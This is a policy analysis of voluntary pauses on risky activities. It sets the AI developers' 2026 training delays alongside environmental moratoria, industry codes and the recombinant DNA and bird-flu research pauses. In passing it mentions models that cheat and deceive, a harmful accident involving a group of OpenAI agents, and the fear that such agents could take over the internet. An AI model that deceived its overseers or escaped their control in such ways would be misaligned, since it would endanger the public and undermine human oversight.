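Anthropic's pretraining delay is the clearest example of a precautionary pause. Amodei said it was not a response to a security incident or a credible concern of one, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and an accident involving OpenAI's agents had shown what a badly behaved group of models could do. He wanted every frontier company to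 act as if that accident had happened to it.

Anthropic's precautions are also partly self-interested. A thief who copied the weights of a frontier model would get much of what the company had spent years and billions of dollars developing, so a delay to guard them protects its investors as well as the public. Better alignment is also useful to customers, most of whom want an agent that follows its instructions.

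Amodei had previously seen little sense in a pause. He wrote that in 2023 it was unclear what developers would do with the extra time, because the models of that period couldn't act in the world coherently enough to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models cheat and deceive in ways researchers can study. This is a reasonable defence of his change of mind, though a critic could answer that it is risky to wait until models are dangerous before making time to study them.

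In the same essay, Amodei said that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's six-week delay is between 6% and 12% of that time, and it applies to only one company. Amodei also worried that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's might be able to take over the internet. If he is right about the danger, Anthropic's delay is too short to deal with it and is mainly useful as an example to others.

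### What competitors did meanwhile

Anthropic did not join OpenAI's summer pause. Axios wrote that both companies were slowing some releases, "but neither is stopping". Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to pause again. Anthropic released two more models on 9 November, while its own next pretraining run was on hold.

Google was even busier. On 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon, initially with restricted access, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news article hostile to Anthropic, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. According to the article, Google said that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google,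 had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

These releases show that Google did not join a general slowdown, but not that it took advantage of one. A model released in October has usually been in preparation for months, so Google had probably finished most of the training before OpenAI's September pause. Nobody has published evidence of leakage, which would mean that Google trained more, or released sooner, because its rivals had stopped.

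### What six weeks costs

Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would halve a three-month lead for Anthropic, or put it six weeks behind Google if the two were level.

The actual loss could be smaller, because researchers can improve their methods on small models while they wait and then begin the large run with a better design. It could also be larger, because Anthropic has moved staff off that work as well. Either way, most of the loss will appear later. A model goes through further training and testing after pretraining, so a run that starts in January instead of November can't affect sales until well into 2027.

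Delay can be expensive for developers. The policy analyst Dean Ball, arguing against government delays to releases, said that a developer recovers much of a frontier model's training cost in the first few months after release (quoted in Willison, 2026). Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week of delay takes a week from the most profitable period. This argument applies most directly to a finished model such as GPT-6.1 Astra. It applies less to a pretraining delay, because a later model might have its profitable months later, unless a competitor releases one first.

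Nobody seems to have measured how much developers lost by pausing. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November of a "real competitive cost" from the September pause, but gave no figures for either. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, but outsiders can't check how large that lead was. Both companies have some reason to exaggerate, because they would like credit for making a sacrifice.

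Share prices are also weak evidence. Anthropic's shares had been trading for only eleven days when Amodei published his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. They rose about 7% that morning. But Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close, which forced some funds to buy them. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus before they bought any shares.

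Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after Amodei wrote in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own where possible, according to Mynavi News. Investors apparently paid more attention to the threat to software companies than to the six weeks.

### The critics

Some critics think the pauses are much too small. In a response to Amodei's November essay, thezvi called Anthropic's standard of responsible behaviour "woefully inadequate" and objected that the company is racing to build superintelligence in order to set an example for others. Amodei rejects a pause in AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That objection doesn't apply to a pause that includes those states, and thezvi wants him to say whether he would support one that included everybody.

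Amodei's two other reasons are the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice in time. This is a serious gap in the promise because the company decides when the condition is met, as with the thresholds in safety frameworks.

In a narrower complaint, Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's June offer to slow down if every rival did the same, arguing that Anthropic would never have to keep this promise because one rival would always refuse. The November delay doesn't depend on rivals, which is an improvement, but it lasts only until Anthropic is satisfied. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research under its 14-day rule. The two are hard to separate, since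 making a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful.

Other critics think Amodei wants too much regulation. In August David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", according to the headline of Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The DMV licenses drivers in many American states, and Americans often use its name as shorthand for slow bureaucracy. Fortune replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

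Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, alleged regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that rules for frontier developers would keep newcomers out and favour companies that can afford large legal teams. He also complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

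The second complaint is stronger than the first. Amodei's law would cover only companies with AI at or near the most capable level, so a small firm like Argil could ignore it. But it could still burden the next company that tried to reach the frontier, and a rule that slows everybody equally tends to preserve the leader's advantage. However, a waiting period before AI can help with AI research would be hardest on the companies that rely most on such help, including Anthropic.

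### Competition law and a joint pause

If several developers paused together, each would lose less to its rivals, but an agreement to train models more slowly could bring the same cartel complaint that Brazil's soy traders faced. Safety concerns may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful.

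Amodei seems to have had this problem in mind in September, when he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked AI progress. He conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

The danger depends on what the companies agree to do. Many industries have common safety standards, and a test that every new model must pass would probably be fairly easy to defend, but a shared limit on how fast companies may improve their products would be much harder. A company can avoid the problem by announcing its own pause and hoping that others follow, as Anthropic has done. But then it has no promise from anyone else, and in the first section's example every firm carried on when it had no promise from the others.

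To check a joint pause, developers would want to know a good deal about each other's training runs, which could raise antitrust concerns. Brazil's competition investigators objected to the soy traders partly because they were sharing commercially sensitive information. Outside evaluators could reduce this problem by working inside each company and telling the others only whether it had kept its promise. Amodei considers these evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give evaluators access similar to employees', but thezvi reports that neither has fully done so, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

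A check would also have to be quick, because a company has little reason to join a pause if it expects to stay paused after others restart. If Anthropic had matched OpenAI's September pause and waited for OpenAI to announce the restart, it would have stayed paused for 22 days while OpenAI was training again.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They want developers to agree limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise those limits as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had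 adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises their argument that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind.

OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds by combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. It has promised to publish its own figures even though they could help competitors. A common measure would make an agreement easier to check, and Amodei welcomed the idea.

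But Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture some improvements, such as better step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so nobody else can verify them. Altman and Brockman do not say where to set the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They do write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. That is the most far-reaching promise either company has made, but it is not yet clear what would count as breaking it.

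### Why Amodei wants a law

Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His proposed law would replace Anthropic's 14-day experiment with a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. A government agency could extend the wait. Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they started training it or using it internally, and again before releasing it. They would also have to report serious incidents publicly, so a company could no longer choose to wait a month before disclosing one.

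A law could solve several of these problems together. If every American developer had to wait, none would lose business to the others, and they would not need an agreement among themselves that might break competition law. Inspectors could demand information that a company would not volunteer to a rival. Developers would also not decide for themselves when they had done enough to stop waiting.

The 90-day wait would not bind developers in China. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so the wait equals a quarter to a half of that lead. A developer would lose less than that, because while it waited it could sell the new model, use it for safety research, and keep working with human researchers and older models. But the wait would apply after every large advance, so the losses could add up. Amodei wants to keep restricting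 exports of advanced chips to China while the two governments negotiate on safety. Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates, and that the government could find ways to manage the risk.

Congress is very unlikely to pass such a law by January, when Anthropic will have to decide whether its security and alignment work is good enough to begin pretraining. If Google or OpenAI has released a much better model by then, Anthropic will be under more pressure to start.

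## What the nine cases have in common and where they differ

In six of the nine cases, the activity stopped for a time or never began. A request or a public promise was probably a main cause in only three of those: Soco's decision not to drill in Virunga, the end of the big driftnet fleets, and the soy moratorium.

| Case | Who asked or promised | Cost of stopping | Who else could carry on | Pressure | How outsiders could check | Outcome | How long it held |
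|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabiluka mine | World Heritage Committee asked Australia | some months' delay | nobody, as one firm held the lease | threat of Danger listing; later a contract with landowners | visible site | Australia refused; nobody mined, mostly for other reasons | no work since 1999 |
| Virunga oil | Committee asked the DRC; Soco promised | oil that Soco had not yet found | any company the DRC licensed | publicity, a complaint under OECD guidelines | campaigners watched the park | the DRC refused; Soco did not drill | until Soco's licence lapsed in 2015; the DRC offered blocks again in 2022 |
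| Dams and city building | Committee asked several governments | up to more than half of a country's power supply | no other builder, but other lenders | Danger listing, removal from the List | visible sites | most building went ahead; Belize banned offshore oil | in Belize, since 2017 |
| Driftnets | UN General Assembly asked all states | a catch worth $785m a year | smaller fleets, such as Italy's | American import bans | observers, satellites, air patrols | the three main fleets stopped | since 1992 |
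| Amazon soy | Greenpeace asked; traders promised | little | buyers of the other 10% or so | customers abroad | satellite maps, audits | traders complied, then most left | 2006 to January 2026 |
| Seabed mining | 46 governments asked | little so far | any firm with one willing government | voting rules, some banks' refusals | buyers' pledges unchecked | no commercial mining, mostly for other reasons | not yet tested |
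| AI open letters | Future of Life Institute asked all developers in 2023 | six months of progress | every other developer | publicity | no method | no leading developer announced a pause | not at all |
| AI danger thresholds | developers promised | a delayed or abandoned model | every other developer | reputation, a little state law | mostly developers' own reports | some extra safeguards, no model known to be abandoned | Anthropic's original pledge lasted from 2023 to February 2026 |
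| AI pauses of 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic announced them | days or weeks of progress | every other developer | fear of more accidents | mostly the companies' word | parts of the work stopped | eleven days to several weeks; one delay continues |

### The size of the stakes

Actors mostly stopped when they had little to lose by stopping. The soy traders could still buy soy grown on millions of hectares of previously cleared land, Soco gave up its search before it had found oil, and the AI developers lost a few weeks on some of their models. Ethiopia and Tanzania both refused, and they would have lost far more by stopping.

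How much the decision-maker would lose, relative to what it has, predicts the outcome better than the value of the activity does. More than 16,000 people crewed the driftnet ships, but governments made the decision, and squid and tuna were a tiny part of the economies of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Gibe III, by contrast, was a large part of Ethiopia's power supply. Jabiluka doesn't fit this pattern, because Australia refused a pause of only some months.

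A cheap halt can still be worth a lot to other people, as the forest saved by the soy moratorium shows.

### Rivals

Competition was not the main obstacle, since the actors without competitors did not comply most readily. ERA held the only lease at Jabiluka, and nobody else was going to dam the Omo or the Rufiji, yet the governments in all three cases refused to stop the work.

Where rivals exist, they matter a good deal. The soy traders had nearly every large buyer on their side, and the driftnet fleets had a common deadline. Google had neither assurance in 2023, when a pause would have kept it behind OpenAI. But in September 2026 OpenAI paused while Google and Anthropic continued to release models. A company can probably tolerate falling eleven days behind, especially if continuing might cause another accident. Competition may therefore limit how long a pause lasts more than it prevents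 one from starting.

Rivals also affect how much a halt achieves, as in Virunga.

### Markets, lenders and laws

Whether a market, a lender or a law backed the request matches the outcome in more of the table's cases than any other factor. The American import ban backed the driftnet moratorium, and foreign customers backed the soy moratorium until a state tax law outweighed their influence. At Jabiluka, an enforceable contract achieved what the World Heritage Committee's request had not. The 2023 open letter had no such backing, and nobody stopped because of it.

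Soco fits less well, because there is no good evidence that any lender or investor threatened it. Publicity and a complaint to an office that couldn't fine it seem to have been enough. The AI pauses of 2026 don't fit at all, unless one counts the lawsuits and lost customers that another accident would have brought. Outside pressure sometimes failed. Chinese banks replaced the European and African lenders at Gibe III, and many Italian boats kept using driftnets even though Italy faced the same threat under American law as Japan.

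This explanation is also rather too easy to fit to any outcome, because almost any threat can be judged strong or weak afterwards, depending on whether the actor gave way. A fair test needs a measure of the threat from before the outcome. The driftnet case comes closest to having one, because trade figures from before the halt show how much South Korea and Taiwan stood to lose. Nobody has a comparable figure for Soco's reputation.

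### Whether outsiders could see a breach

Visibility does little to prevent a breach that nobody can punish. Ethiopia built its dam even though a large dam is about as visible as a breach can be.

The soy moratorium provides better evidence on monitoring than a comparison of the nine cases, because the promise, the crop and the traders were the same throughout. It reduced deforestation on land that was monitored and registered but had no measurable effect on land that was neither. Monitoring probably explains at least part of that difference.

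The AI pauses may be an exception, since companies seem to have carried them out with almost no outside checks, but outsiders would probably not know if a company had secretly broken its pause. They would probably also not know if a carmaker had secretly broken its promise not to buy seabed metals.

### Companies and states

In Virunga the company gave way, but the state didn't. ERA also stopped digging at Jabiluka after Australia had refused to halt the work, though ERA gave its own reasons. Companies may be easier to move because they have customers and shareholders abroad, whereas a government answers to people at home who may want the mine or the electricity.

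Whether the party asked was a state or a company doesn't fully explain who stopped, since Belize and Japan stopped and Google carried on. The table also doesn't separate differences between the parties asked from differences in the power of those asking. Most of the states that refused were answering the World Heritage Committee, which can do little more than embarrass them, while the driftnet states faced the United States. The driftnet states might have refused the Committee as well.

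Unlike companies, states can undo someone else's halt. No oil company can reopen the waters that Belize closed. But Mato Grosso made the soy moratorium too expensive to keep, and the United States is offering permits for seabed mining that the International Seabed Authority has not allowed.

### The chemical industry's code

Studies of voluntary environmental programmes cover far more firms than these nine cases do. One of the best known concerns American chemical companies. A 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but no emission targets. Members graded their own progress, and for the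 first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other firms. They used the toxic releases that American plants must report by law, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and line of business.

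Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, but that check relied on the few firms that joined or left after the start. So the study is good evidence that the code didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

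The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Without data on non-members, the association could have cited its members' falling emissions as a success.

King and Lenox think some firms joined to shield themselves from criticism. The public judged the industry as a whole, so a dirty firm could benefit from the code's reputation without doing much of the work. They contrast the code with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects reactors and that the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The institute had fewer members, they competed less with one another, and a regulator backed it. Twice the institute passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

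Frontier AI developers are few, like the nuclear operators, but they compete much harder. The auditors in the White House accord of September 2026 also have no comparable regulator to report to. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits how far a trade association can punish its own members, so an industry that wants strong penalties may need someone else to apply them.

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King lists three things the more effective programmes share: campaigners or governments that can threaten members, impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules. The soy moratorium had all three in its best years. Responsible Care added outside audits in 2002.

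### Other voluntary programmes

*Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) reviews research on programmes that invite firms to go beyond the law. In its framework, a programme's effect depends mainly on how many firms join and how much each one changes, and both numbers tend to be small. An article in *Resources* (2007), the magazine of an American research institute, put the largest cut in participants' energy use or carbon dioxide emissions at about 5%. If one firm in five joined and cut its emissions by that much, and all the firms were the same size, total emissions would fall by 1%.

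Demanding programmes also attract fewer members (Coglianese and Nash 2016, *Motivating Without Mandates*). Performance Track, an American government programme for environmental leaders, had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. Government inspectors found that some members had more violations and toxic releases than the average for their sector.

Another American programme, 33/50, asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. Khanna and Damon estimated that joining reduced releases by about 28% over the first three years. But Coglianese and Nash report that later researchers found firms had made most of the cuts before the programme began. In the chemical industry, the apparent benefit disappeared when researchers left out two ozone-depleting chemicals, which firms had to phase out anyway under the Montreal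 Protocol.

The government had also announced that it would regulate most of the 17 chemicals, so joining gave firms a chance to act early and in their own way. Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes work best when compulsory rules are a real possibility. Similarly, the driftnet fleets stopped just before an import ban would have taken effect.

A programme's design also seems to matter. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that those with more rigorous internal rules improved members' environmental performance more. The evidence on product labels is thinner. Resources for the Future's *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* found 37 relevant studies of eco-certification, of which only 14 used methods likely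 to give credible results. Six of those 14 found a benefit.

These numbers don't transfer directly to halts, because most of the programmes asked for gradual improvement, and a firm can usually find a few cheap savings. Ending an activity is normally harder. But the soy moratorium reduced deforestation on suitable land by an estimated 35%, well above the limit of 5%, probably because almost every large buyer joined and a farmer who broke the rule lost most of his customers. The programmes with small effects rarely had either feature.

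### The selection problem

The effect of a voluntary programme is hard to measure because firms choose whether to join. Suppose 30 of 100 firms were already planning to cut their emissions by 20%. All 30 join a new programme for the publicity, and the other 70 neither join nor cut their emissions. Members would have cut their emissions by 20% and non-members by nothing, even though the programme had no effect.

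Resources' *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs* reports this difficulty in a study of programmes in the United States, Britain, Denmark, Japan and Germany. It also reports a shortage of good data from before the programmes began. Coglianese's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* reports that the American government never tracked emissions at facilities outside Performance Track, so it couldn't show that members had done anything they wouldn't have done anyway.

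Selection can also make a programme look worse than it is. If the dirtiest firms join because they most need the publicity, they may lag behind firms that stay out even when the programme helps them.

The same problem is worse for AI developers' promises, because there are so few developers and each writes its own promise. The 2025 study of their commitments to the White House had no comparable group of companies that had made no commitments.

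### Non-binding agreements between states

Victor, Raustiala and the political scientist Eugene Skolnikoff led a project that produced fourteen case studies of how countries carried out environmental agreements. Victor agrees with Downs and colleagues that countries kept their binding commitments mainly because they had promised little. In 1985, for example, European states agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30% over eight years. Several had complied almost as soon as they signed because they were already regulating sulphur to clean up city air.

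Non-binding agreements can include stricter demands than binding ones, as Raustiala's North Sea example suggests. Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, found the same pattern in a comparison that also covered air pollution and fishing subsidies. They attribute it mainly to non-binding forums being more flexible about who takes part and which industries they cover. That may help to explain how a demand as severe as the driftnet moratorium passed without a vote, but it doesn't explain why the fleets obeyed.

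Parties can also escape a shared rule when its terms let them decide where it applies. *Compliance with International Environmental Treaties* (1997), a commentary from the same project, describes how North Sea states promised to reduce nutrient pollution that reached sensitive areas. Norway's parliament declared its whole coast sensitive, while Britain declared that its North Sea coast had no such areas. AI developers that set their own danger thresholds have similar freedom.

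According to the commentary, domestic pressure is probably the most important reason states adopt voluntary commitments in most cases. Belize fits that well. The commentary also cites Greenpeace's campaigns against whaling and dumping at sea as examples of how campaigners can enforce a norm that isn't law. WWF did much the same when it held Soco to the World Heritage Committee's position on oil.

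States seldom agree to enforcement in advance, so it usually has to come from outside the procedures they accept. Victor describes how governments that feared strong penalties under the Montreal Protocol would accept only a mild procedure, so the money and trade threats that changed Russia's behaviour had to come from outside that procedure.

### Two pauses in biology

Supporters of the 2023 open letter cited a pause that began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). The first kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

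No violations of the seven-month halt are known. In February 1975 the Asilomar conference, which about 150 people attended, replaced the halt with safety rules that were stricter for experiments likely to be more dangerous. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued its own guidelines, and scientists who ignored them risked losing their grants.

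The second pause concerned H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared an accident or a deliberate release. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day halt to such work. They extended the halt and ended it after a year, saying they had explained the benefits of the work and given governments time to review their policies. Scientists with American funding had to wait a little longer for new federal rules.

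Both pauses held partly because few laboratories could do the experiments and the people asking for a halt were among those who would have done them. The pauses also stopped only a narrow range of work. Scientists had little reason to cheat secretly, because they get credit for an experiment by publishing it, and a paper would have exposed the breach. An AI developer, by contrast, can profit from a model without revealing exactly when the training took place.

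The flu researchers had also done the experiments that caused the alarm before the pause began. Journals published both teams' papers in mid-2012, during the pause, so the teams kept their lead, as OpenAI would have in a 2023 pause.

Above all, hardly any revenue was at stake. Stanford University applied for a patent on a basic method of joining DNA in November 1974, during the halt, so someone already saw commercial potential. But there were no products to sell, and Genentech, one of the first companies built on the method, wasn't founded until 1976. Scientists who waited risked losing credit for a discovery, whereas an AI developer that waited for a year would risk losing customers, staff and its investors' money.

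The AI pauses of 2026 resemble the biologists' more than the pause the Future of Life Institute wanted in 2023. They covered particular kinds of work, and the people doing that work decided on them. This is a reason to expect more short, narrow pauses, but not a long halt to frontier training.

Even in biology, a funder could sustain a pause for longer than the volunteers did. In October 2014, after several accidents in its laboratories, the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make flu and two other viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in December 2017, more than three years later.

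### Why nine cases are not a sample

The record of all nine cases has the same bias as the record of World Heritage disputes, because public disputes get more coverage than quiet compliance. Suppose governments and companies quietly honour 600 of 1,000 requests and refuse the other 400. If writers cover 1% of the successes and 10% of the refusals, the published record will contain 6 successes and 40 refusals. A reader would then estimate a success rate of 13% instead of the actual 60%.

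The selection of cases can also favour successes, because campaigners publicise their victories and biologists still talk about Asilomar partly because it worked. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the share of the nine cases in which an activity stopped is almost useless for estimating how often requests work in general.

The cases are also not independent. The World Heritage Committee made the requests in three of them, and the AI cases involve many of the same companies. The tally depends on what counts as one case. Belize is in the same row as two dams, a bridge and a football stadium, and counting each separately would add four refusals and one success.

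Nine cases are also too few to separate the possible explanations. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, and the table can cover at most nine of them. For example, most of the cases with a strong threat behind them also had some form of monitoring, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

A proper estimate would follow a random sample from a complete list of requests, including forgotten ones. The World Heritage Committee publishes its decisions, so a researcher could do this for its requests to halt building or mining. Records for most other bodies are poor. Raj and Foti (2023), writing for the Open Government Partnership, an alliance of governments that make voluntary reform promises, looked for data on how often members of international initiatives complete what they promise. They found usable figures for only seven initiatives. Completion rates varied widely, and Raj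 and Foti declined to draw strong conclusions from so few initiatives.
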